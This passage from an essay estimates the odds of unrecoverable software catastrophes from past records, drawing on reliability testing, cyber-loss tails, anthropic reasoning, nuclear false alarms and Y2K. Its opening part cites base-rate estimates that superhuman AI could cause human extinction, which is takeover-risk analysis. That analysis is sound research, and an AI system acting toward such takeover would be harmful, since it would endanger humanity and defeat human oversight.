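Lewis's list of famine forecasts and peak oil uses another reference class, things people once feared. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that such lists prove almost nothing, because anyone can make a second list of dangers that people ignored until the harm was great. His own list includes tobacco, lead in petrol and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. He argues that anyone using false alarms as evidence would have to show that they are more common than ignored warnings, and he doubts that anyone has done so or could.

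Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. People who worry about AI like to mention that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. This shows only that experts are sometimes wrong. Alexander allows that a past false alarm would be weak evidence if someone had picked it at random from all past alarms, but people who cite false alarms usually look for ones that suit them.

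His objection works against Lewis's list but is much weaker against the list of repaired outages. Those outages happened, so they are evidence about recovery even if we don't know how often people panic. Who picked the cases still matters, but Johansmeyer at least searched for every event above a fixed cost.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander compares two base rates for the risk that AI will kill humanity. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has done so, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species followed an earlier one, and says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. People who discuss AI risk call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Alexander thinks base rates don't make the question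 any easier, because each side still has to argue that its comparison is the better one.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate base rates for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons gave a weighted average of about 0.005%, and the effect of newly dominant species on other species gave 6.7%. Past inventions that had seemed threatening gave either 0.6% or 6.3%, although none had caused extinction. Those two figures match about eighty and about seven trials without an extinction, respectively, so we would expect this gap if he counted single inventions in one case and broad categories in the other.

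His class of product defects, which covers car recalls, withdrawn drugs and recalled meat, is the closest to faulty code. The share of products with a serious defect ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%, depending on the product and on what counted as serious. Across all the classes, his starting estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and its subject is superhuman AI, so his percentages don't carry over to a bad software update. His defence of the method is still useful. He argues that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. To reach a very low estimate for agent-written code, a skeptic has to rely on the class of ordinary software failures, and premise 3 is the claim that agent-written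 code belongs in that class.

### What clean running can prove about a single program

Software engineers have faced a narrower version of this problem for decades, because regulators want proof that the programs in aircraft and reactors almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considers a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait would still be 114 years. Testers can rarely run more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

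A target of one failure in a billion hours for a critical aircraft system is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft may carry many such systems.

They also found that an observer who starts with no opinion should, after any period without failure, expect a 50% chance of another failure-free period of the same length. This observer must watch a program run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion. By the same rule, fifty years without an unrecoverable catastrophe would give us even odds of another fifty. A good record can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

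A record without failures is especially weak evidence about whether safeguards will fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that back each other up, each failing about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

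In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers let engineers simulate far more testing than before, although doubts about the testing equipment then matter more. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since that depends on the system and the evidence. But no one can simulate 10,000 copies of a society. Skeptics don't need to show that the annual risk is anywhere near as low as one in a billion, but showing by counting alone that it is below one in a thousand would still take about 3,000 years without an unrecoverable catastrophe.

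### Why the worst loss so far is a poor guide to the next

A skeptic might point out that the sizes of past software failures are also evidence. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, far too little to ruin a society. How well those losses predict the size of the next record failure depends on how failure sizes are distributed. Anyone who has measured the heights of a million adults can expect the next record-holder to be only slightly taller than the last. The same reasoning fails for quantities with a heavy tail, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow.

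Cyber losses have a very heavy tail. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020 and found 3,792 with usable figures for the loss and the company. Its processing errors category, which includes software bugs, holds only 39 losses, with a median of $2.6 million and a mean of $86 million, so a few giant losses account for most of the money. In most categories, the tail was so heavy that the theoretical average loss was infinite. Every real loss is finite, but the average of past losses never settles because a new giant loss eventually raises it.

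Researchers use a tail index, a, to measure how quickly larger losses become less likely. The chance of a loss above x shrinks in proportion to x^(−a). If a is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports earlier estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of cyber losses.

The most relevant study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), uses Johansmeyer's list. The researchers wanted to know how often much larger events should occur, but had too few catastrophes to fit a curve, so they used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events that had hit at least two organisations. It found more than 150, which they called "cyber kittens". Since insurance payments do not measure the full economic loss, they ranked the events by number of victims,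 adjusted for the number of claims available from each year. All four catastrophes from those years ranked in the top ten.

The sizes were consistent with a power law in which an event ten times as large is five to seven times as rare. Under this law, between one in seven and one in five of the events that break the current record will exceed it at least tenfold. The average loss is infinite because a tenfold increase in loss makes an event only five to seven times as rare, so the rarest events contribute the most to the expected loss.

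Henderson and colleagues' forecast is still fairly reassuring. They expect an event a hundred times as large as the worst of 2020–2024 about once every 206 years, and put its cost at $100 billion to $250 billion. They call this catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with what insurers face elsewhere. But the forecast goes far beyond the data and fits poorly with Johansmeyer's older entries. He estimates that SoBig and MyDoom, which struck in consecutive years, each cost more than $70 billion in 2025 dollars. Either those estimates are much too high or the risk was far greater then, in which case it could change again.

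Scenario models support the same conclusion as the power law. *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, by Eling and his co-authors, models six severe attacks on the American economy because they consider historical data too sparse for estimating extreme losses. The worst attack, on hospitals, cost between $6 billion and $62 billion, depending largely on how quickly the hospitals recovered. The upper estimate is 0.3% of the country's annual output. The modellers chose the recovery times, so their results estimate the cost of an outage if people recover and are not evidence that they will.

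None of these studies measures unrecoverable harm directly. A country can absorb a loss of $250 billion if its institutions still work, and a curve of dollar losses doesn't show where they would stop working. Because the tail is heavy, the fact that the worst loss so far was bearable doesn't show that the next will be too. But the heavy tail isn't enough to estimate the probability of the catastrophe in premise 1.

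### The skeptic's reply

A skeptic can fairly object that this counting ignores what we know about software. Nobody starts from Laplace's uniform prior. Skeptics can point to a mechanism for repair, the reversibility that Johansmeyer describes, which made an unrecoverable catastrophe look unlikely before anyone counted the years without one, and the record since is merely consistent with that expectation.

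Winkler and colleagues support this way of reasoning. In the contrast-agent example, they replace the uniform prior with one based on the old agent. This prior has an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate of the new agent's risk is 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11% instead of the 1.8% from the uniform prior. Because background knowledge makes the bound about sixteen times tighter, it would be a mistake to ignore it.

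The reply is statistically sound, but it leaves the skeptic defending an initial belief rather than the historical record. Suppose a skeptic starts with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and is as sure of it as if it came from 10,000 years of observation. Fifty years without an unrecoverable catastrophe would lower the estimate only from 0.01% to about 0.00995%, so almost all of the skeptic's confidence would still come from the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software testing. An engineer who can test a program for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing, essentially has to believe that before the test starts.

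The repair mechanism probably justifies such a low starting point for ordinary failures. People constantly restart programs and restore backups, which tests the mechanism far more often than twenty-four large incidents could. But these repairs test it only where the damage stayed inside the computer and someone had the authority to install a clean copy. Neither the Therac-25 case nor the Parity case met both conditions. If a large failure removed those conditions for a whole society, the skeptic would have only the count of years without an unrecoverable catastrophe, which cannot lower the bound below several per cent a year.

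## Selection effects in the record of failures

The rule of three assumes that the count of zero catastrophes is correct, but the count could be too low. A failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it, and the survivors of a lesser failure may hide it, miss it or classify it as something else. Philosophers have mostly debated the failures with no survivors, but for software the bigger problem is failures that people survived and didn't record.

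### Failures with no survivors

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record makes the deadliest events look rarer than they are. In its example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption.

Imagine 200 planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 100 of them, and people survive on only 10 of those. Nothing happens on the other 100. That leaves historians on 110 planets, and on 10 of these they find an eruption in their past, which is one in eleven, or about 9%. The true chance was 50%, so the survivors' records understate it by a factor of 5.5. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving one, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

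PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

The gap widens as survival becomes less likely. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it leaves out the survivors' own survival as evidence. Suppose half of all planets are dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption, and half are safer, with a 20% chance. A historian finds no eruption in her planet's past. If she takes her survival for granted, she learns little, because 91% of the surviving dangerous planets and 98% of the surviving safer ones have had no eruption. That favours the safer kind by only 1.07 to 1. But people survive on 82% of the safer planets and 55% of the dangerous ones, so her survival favours the safer kind by 1.49 to 1. Multiplied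 together, the two ratios favour the safer kind by 1.6 to 1.

Thomas imagines a Martian who watches from her own planet and was never at risk. She would compare an 80% chance of no eruption with a 50% chance, and would also get 1.6 to 1. She has the same evidence about eruptions as a person on Earth, so they should reach the same conclusion, even though only she could have lived to see a fatal eruption. Thomas says that people who correct for the shadow commit base-rate neglect, because they forget how likely the safer planets already were, given that anyone is alive.

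The correction for selection effects is modest even in a case well suited to it. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often a cosmic event might destroy planets, using the ages of planets so that the estimate didn't rely on Earth's survival. They found an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. Thomas applies the ordinary method, the rule of three, to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gets at least 4.5 billion years.

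Thomas admits that his argument depends on disputed choices about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. One standard treatment, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if one were a random pick from everyone who actually exists. Another, the self-indication assumption, also gives extra weight to universes with more people. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an essay on an online forum, applies both to the Cold War. It assumes that a cold war had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending humanity, with the two equally likely at the start. Humanity would survive 1% of the time in the dangerous case and 90% of the time in the safer one, so anyone alive afterwards should favour the safer case by 90 to 1. The self-indication assumption starts with a lower probability of high risk, 43.6% instead of 50%, because dangerous worlds contain fewer people on average. But both treatments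 end at the same odds, because every world that a survivor could still be in has the same population.

Some writers still disagree. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues that if many worlds exist, a few would escape nuclear war even at high risk, so our escape tells us little about how high the risk was. This seems hasty, because a larger share of the safer worlds would survive, and a survivor should still suspect that she lives in one of them. Writers also still debate how to treat one's own existence as evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which is about life on other planets, proposes a rule that also takes into account how an observer came to be the one doing the reasoning, though it stays within ordinary Bayesian inference.

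Skeptics don't need to settle this debate to defend premise 1, because the anthropic shadow hides only failures that leave no observers. If software had permanently ruined one country since the 1970s, its neighbours, trading partners and refugees would have reported it. Even if we accept the formula of Ćirković and his co-authors, the effect is tiny for software. If the annual risk were 6%, the most that the rule of three allows, and someone would survive to record 99% of catastrophes, the record would understate the risk by about 1%. Thomas's reply that survival is evidence of low risk adds nothing to the skeptics' case, because they already used that evidence when they counted fifty years without a catastrophe.

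### Failures that nobody counts

Many people are usually in a position to notice a software failure, but they may not recognise it as one. In silent data corruption, a faulty program or processor stores a wrong value and reports success. Suppose the hospital group's payroll program miscalculates the pension contributions of one employee in fifty. Nothing crashes, so nobody investigates, and the backup system copies the wrong figures every night. If the group keeps backups for a year and a clerk notices the error after two years, no correct copy is left. The group may or may not be able to rebuild the figures from old payslips. Either way, the failure is unlikely to appear on a list of outages.

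A software failure can also be missing from the record because people blamed someone else for it. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its Horizon accounting software showed shortfalls. Courts convicted many of them of theft or false accounting. The High Court did not rule until 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024, after some of those convicted had died. Anyone compiling a list of software failures in 2005 would have left Horizon out, because official records listed the shortfalls as hundreds of separate crimes.

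Companies that never recovered are easy to miss too. Thomas gives the example of a man who studies ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet to find out whether the diet protects the heart. None has had a fatal heart attack, but he can conclude almost nothing from this, because he looked only at people who had reached 100. A survey of how long companies took to recover from an outage has the same flaw, because it leaves out the companies that closed.

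It is hard to say how many failures go unreported, because no one can count a hidden failure until someone discovers it. Military records allow a rough check because governments sometimes release them decades later. The summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Can't Trust Gov. Figures About Nuke Close Calls* (2023) describes the Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents as inaccurate and missing key events. There may be hundreds more accidents, depending on how loosely one defines the term. False missile warnings have also stayed secret for a long time. The public did not know that American systems had produced one on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* in 2012, and the details are still classified.

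Companies don't have the Pentagon's reasons for secrecy, so we can't infer from these omissions what share of business failures goes unreported. Most of the missing cases are probably small faults that a technician fixed quickly, and including them would help the skeptics by raising the rate of recovery. But the record also lacks permanent losses and near misses, which are the cases that matter here. This bias doesn't affect Premise 1, but it means a published list of failures can't be used to estimate how often organisations recover, or how often a small failure nearly became a large one.

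### The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Everyone survives a near miss, so we can study near misses to learn about disasters that would have left few people to describe them. The best-known examples involving computers are false warnings of nuclear attack. American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, but the warning time for missiles from nearby submarines was only a few minutes.

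On 9 November 1979, shortly before 9 a.m., screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, senior officers at all three began a conference, and underground crews who controlled nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the software's output had somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The alarm ended when officers found that other warning systems showed no missiles. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

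In June 1980, a fault corrupted a routine message in which a NORAD computer reported how many missiles the sensors had detected, normally 000. On 3 June the digit 2 replaced some of the zeros, so the command in charge of the bombers was told that 2, and then 200, submarine-launched missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines, and the airborne command post taxied into position. Commanders went no further because the sensors showed nothing unusual. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June the error recurred and set off another alert. A declassified chronology at the National Security Archive indicates that officers convened a conference at 19:51 that day and ended it about two minutes later.

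The Pentagon blamed the false warnings on a chip that cost 46 cents, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found wider problems, which its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed to poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers. In later testimony, GAO (1985) traced the false warnings to lax test procedures as well as the chip.

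Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, wrote that William Odom, a military assistant, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning him when Odom called a third time to say that other systems had detected no launches. Even for a call this important, the record is unclear about the date. The National Security Archive gives November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, gives 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, while Gates's explanation, that someone had loaded exercise tapes by mistake, fits November.

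The outcome of the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 depended more on one person. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a new satellite system to report one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the new system and partly because he doubted the Americans would start a war with five missiles. Ground radar could not have detected any missiles until several minutes later. Relations with the United States were especially bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before.

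### Estimating rare accidents from near misses

Engineers use near misses, which they call precursors, to estimate the chance of accidents too rare to count. American nuclear regulators have long analysed reactor incidents in this way. For each incident, they list the remaining safeguards that could have prevented a serious accident and estimate the chance that all of them would have failed. They then add up these chances and divide the total by the number of years of reactor operation.

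Suppose researchers found ten software near misses in fifty years and judged that each had a 2% chance of becoming an unrecoverable catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes would be 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 in fifty years, or 0.4% a year. That is far below the 6% upper bound from the rule of three, so evidence from near misses could support the skeptics. But if each near miss had a 20% chance, the estimate would be 4% a year.

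The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show which figure is right. All ten near misses would end safely 82% of the time if each had a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and 11% of the time if each had a 20% chance. By the usual 5% convention, ten safe endings rule out only chances above about 26%. The analysts therefore have to base the 2% figure on a close study of the safeguards, including whether one fault could disable several of them together.

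They also need a full list of near misses. If people report only half of them, the estimate will be half as large as it should be. Peter Madsen, a management researcher, found that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, instead of passing them off as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*). A fall in the number of recorded near misses could therefore mean that a system has become safer or that people have stopped paying attention.

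### Luck or working safeguards

People are bad at recognising luck when things turn out well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or had a near miss, in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

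Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, their decision to take more risk can't be defended as a statistical inference from the near miss, an explanation that Dillon and Tinsley considered.

How people interpret a near miss also matters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. This held for people with different amounts of expertise. However, near misses don't always make people careless. Dillon's *Close encounters*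 describes a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran arrived later that year.

Skeptics can reply that safeguards, rather than luck, contained the false nuclear alarms, and that every error a safeguard stops is evidence that it works. Brown took this view in a memo to Carter, quoted by Time, in which he wrote that false warnings would recur but that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater investigated the June 1980 alerts for the Senate in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence analyst Huessy reads their findings as debunking the claim that false warnings nearly led to war.

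The experiments don't refute this reply. Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and they exclude last-minute rescues. This definition guaranteed that participants who felt safe were wrong. There was no such guarantee with the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and there is some evidence that officers learned from them. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair wrote that warning systems kept failing after 1980 without triggering alert measures.

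But a handful of alarms is far too little evidence for "no chance". The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that the same errors could have turned out worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Odom himself, in a 1979 memo released by the National Security Archive (2019), argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough". Safeguards can also weaken over time. Blair thought this had happened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way.

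To tell luck from working safeguards, we can ask what would have happened with other people on duty. In June 1980, the satellite and radar data would have contradicted the computer whoever was watching. In 1983, a less doubtful officer might have reported the false alarm as a real attack. The Lion Air crash is a clearer warning. The plane had landed safely with the same fault the day before, but that landing did not prove that pilots could handle it.

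It also helps to know how many safeguards were left when an error was caught. A system that regularly catches an error only at the fourth check is in worse shape than one that catches it at the first, although the outcome is the same. If errors are caught at earlier checks over the years, and people still report incidents just as carefully, the safeguards are probably improving.

The best evidence comes from deliberately testing the safeguards. The hospital group could wipe a copy of its payroll system without warning the staff and see whether they can rebuild it from the backups before payday, then repeat the test with the most experienced technician on holiday. We would learn more about recovery from a hundred drills like this, with both successes and failures published, than from another year without an incident.

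## The year 2000 bug and the effect of preventive spending

Even a complete record of failures would understate the danger if people had prevented the worst ones. Both sides cite the year 2000 bug, or Y2K, as an example. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for it in the late 1990s, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Either the repairs worked or most of them were unnecessary, and the lesson skeptics can draw depends on which is true.

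### The fault and how programmers repaired it

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved some of it by storing the year 1950 as 50. American data standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed the short form, and it stayed in use long after memory became cheap. To work out in 1999 the age of someone born in 1950, a program subtracted 50 from 99 and got 49. A year later the same program would calculate

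00 − 50 = −50

*New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) describes three things that could happen next. The program might carry on normally because its task didn't depend on the date, it might crash, or it might accept −50 as a real age and save it, slowly filling the database with errors. The third outcome is silent data corruption, like the wrong pension contributions in the payroll example. It was almost impossible to predict which would happen in a particular system.

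Some of the failures would come before midnight on 31 December 1999. In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working for a bank that began installing new accounting software in 1986. His manager noticed that it used two-digit years. Deposits with a 180-day term would go wrong 180 days before the end of 1999, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The manager warned his superiors, who replied furiously that the board had approved the plan, and he resigned a few months later. The bank eventually spent a fortune on the problem. It had customised the software so heavily that it could not install the corrected version until programmers had removed most of the changes.

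A repair project began with an inventory, because few organisations had a complete list of their systems. Even the US Department of Defense did not know how many critical systems it had, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Programmers then had two main ways to fix the dates. With date expansion, they rewrote the stored years, and every program that read them, to use four digits. With windowing, they left the data alone and added a rule for interpreting two-digit years, such as reading 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999.

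Windowing was quicker but only postponed the problem. It also created a new risk when systems exchanged data. If one system switched centuries at 30 and another at 50, the first would read the year 40 as 1940 and the second as 2040. Some organisations did even less and set their computers' clocks back.

Testing was the largest part of preparing for Y2K. In *Reflection on Y2K*, D. Allen Young (2000) estimated from his experience managing these projects that it took 50% to 80% of the total effort. Teams had to test nearly everything, including programs they had not changed, in case they had missed something. Young came across a system written in 1999, when the bug was well known, that still used two-digit years.

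### What the work cost

In the best-known forecast, the consultancy Gartner Group predicted that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion fixing the bug. Forecasters usually multiplied the number of lines of code by a price per line, and published prices ranged from 50 cents to $3. John Koskinen, who led the White House's work on the bug, called the early estimates "pretty much guesses" in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000).

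In 1996 experts expected it to cost $1 or $2 to fix each line of code, rising to more than $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. But automated tools cut the price to a few cents, according to the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body created with United Nations backing to help countries share information. Total budgets did not fall in the same way. The US federal government first expected to spend less than $3 billion but spent about $8.3 billion, probably because changing the code was a small part of the job compared with finding and testing it.

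Nobody knows how much the world spent on preventing year 2000 failures. Koskinen preferred a figure of about $200 billion, which assumed that the Commerce Department's estimate of $100 billion for the United States was about half of the total. International Data Corporation, a market research company, estimated $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist estimated $500 billion. All these figures include new equipment that organisations would have bought within a few years anyway, so they overstate the cost of prevention.

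### What failed

Joel Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, gave Congress a list of failures on behalf of its audit office, GAO, less than four weeks after the date change. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a longer report from September, adds later ones. These are some of the most significant:

| When | What failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 1999 | Card terminals in British shops that looked four days ahead | About 5% of the terminals supplied by banks had problems, and most worked again by 30 December |
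| 1 January 2000 | The ground station for a US intelligence satellite system | The Defense Department used backup procedures until 3 January |
| 1 January | Wind-shear warnings for aircraft at eight American sites | Staff restarted the systems, which took between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 1 to 19 January | Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers | Staff worked by hand until technicians had fixed all the servers |
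| Early January | Card payments at more than 7,000 small American merchants | Customers received over 470,000 duplicate charges |
| January to mid-February | Bills sent to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people | At least 50,475 claims carried a date in 1900 or 2099 |
| 29 February | Louisiana's system for checking who qualified for Medicaid | It rejected the leap day and was down for about ten hours |

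People fixed nearly all of these failures within days or weeks. One of the most serious, at a hospital in Sheffield, England, was not discovered until May. A computer there had miscalculated pregnant women's ages since January and given 154 of them wrong estimates of the chance that their baby had Down's syndrome. Fixing the program could not undo decisions that women had already made, so this was a smaller permanent loss, caused by silent corruption rather than a crash.

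The official lists are certainly incomplete. Companies did not have to report failures, and many had no reason to mention a fault they had fixed within an hour. Thirty-two countries, including Germany and Britain, reported no incidents to the international centre's website, although reliable news services had described many. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The lists may also include failures unrelated to the bug, because his committee could not verify each one. But journalists around the world were looking for disasters that week and would hardly have missed the collapse of a power grid or a banking system.

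### The argument for fix on failure

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) makes the fullest case that most of the money was wasted. He argues that fix on failure would have been the right policy for the vast majority of systems, except for a few critical ones that had to be available continuously.

His main evidence comes from countries and small businesses that did little to prepare. Italy was widely considered the least prepared of the rich countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the head of that body estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British campaign group, advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble. The news site The Conversation names South Korea and Russia as other countries that did little and had few problems. Small businesses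 in English-speaking countries also entered the new year with much of the work undone, and few of them reported failures.

Before 2000, Anderson had noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds on the bug, while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He concluded that one of the two groups had to be making a serious mistake.

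Quiggin also argues that people could have known by mid-1999 that the danger was small. Many organisations started their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their programs already had to handle dates in 2000. Gartner had forecast that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by that ratio Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

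This inference is hasty. If critical failures averaged three a year, about 5% of years would still have none (the rule of three), and on Gartner's proportions an expected three in 1999 would mean five or six in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired their most important systems by 1999, so that year didn't show what would have happened without repairs. It did provide good evidence about minor faults. In surveys taken before the date change, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K failures, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, concluded that companies could fix most such problems without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin reasonably takes this as an admission that fix on failure worked for small firms.

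To explain why sensible organisations would pay for so much work if it was unnecessary, Quiggin points to the incentives of the people who made the decisions. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money but might lose his job, or face a lawsuit, if something broke. A manager who recommended checking everything was safe either way, since he could credit his programme if nothing broke in January. Anderson gives a more trivial example from Cambridge University, where one department used the bug to justify requesting a new microwave oven for its staff room.

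### Why the unprepared had so little trouble

Defenders of the spending have four main explanations for Italy and the small firms, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

One explanation is that people who did nothing were using products the manufacturers had already repaired. The Conversation states this as a fact with little evidence, but other sources make it plausible. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports from a conference of Y2K managers that only six to eight companies made the control systems that worried people most, which balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks. A repair by one of these companies could therefore help customers in many countries.

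Anderson's survey of the university's systems shows how easily suppliers' preventive work could go unnoticed. He found no bug that would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored it until January. But several machines, including expensive scanners, would have failed without software patches, which their suppliers had delivered in time. Someone who waits until January to install such a patch is fixing on failure, but the fix is quick only because the supplier has already written the patch.

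The duplicate card charges are the best test of this explanation, because thousands of merchants used the same product on the same date. The vendor said it had told customers in February 1999 that they needed an upgrade, and the merchants who never installed it produced the duplicate charges. So the fault was real, and the upgrade protected only those who installed it. The case also supports Quiggin, since the harm was modest and the card companies had reversed most of the charges by 26 January.

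Quiggin replies that if countries such as Italy could copy solutions from the United States, Australia should have waited and copied them too. That would have been a good strategy for Australia, but not for every country at once, because the countries that started early produced the information and cheap tools that made a late start possible. For example, according to Koskinen, engineers spent about a year testing lifts before they learned that lifts had no Y2K problem, and anyone who started later could skip that work.

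The explanation that unprepared countries depended less on computers is convincing for poor countries but not for Italy or South Korea, which used computers widely. Many power and telephone systems in developing countries had analogue controls that didn't depend on the date, and staff could also do the work by hand. Kazakhstan reported that workers at one power station had run a process manually since 1 January, with 250 devices to control at each power unit, because the faulty systems were too expensive to replace. The international centre tried to allow for such differences with an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, but the index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The centre attributes the gap partly to the falling cost of repairs and partly to spending that was easier to see in some countries than in others, but it can't show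 how much each mattered.

Some of Italy's repair work may have gone unnoticed because private companies did it. When the country's coordinator began calling the main utilities in 1999, they told him they had already fixed the problem. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and other key businesses for some time, and no one had thought to tell the government. The Senate committee also concluded that it had underestimated both the influence of multinationals and the amount of repair work done in the last two months of 1999. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European engineers helped repair essential equipment, and operators ran some power stations by hand.

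These accounts are consistent with one another and come from people who were close to the work. But most of those people had recommended the spending, and their forecasts for Italy and Russia had just proved wrong. None of the accounts includes a figure for what Italian companies spent, so we know that hidden work existed but not whether there was enough of it to explain the result.

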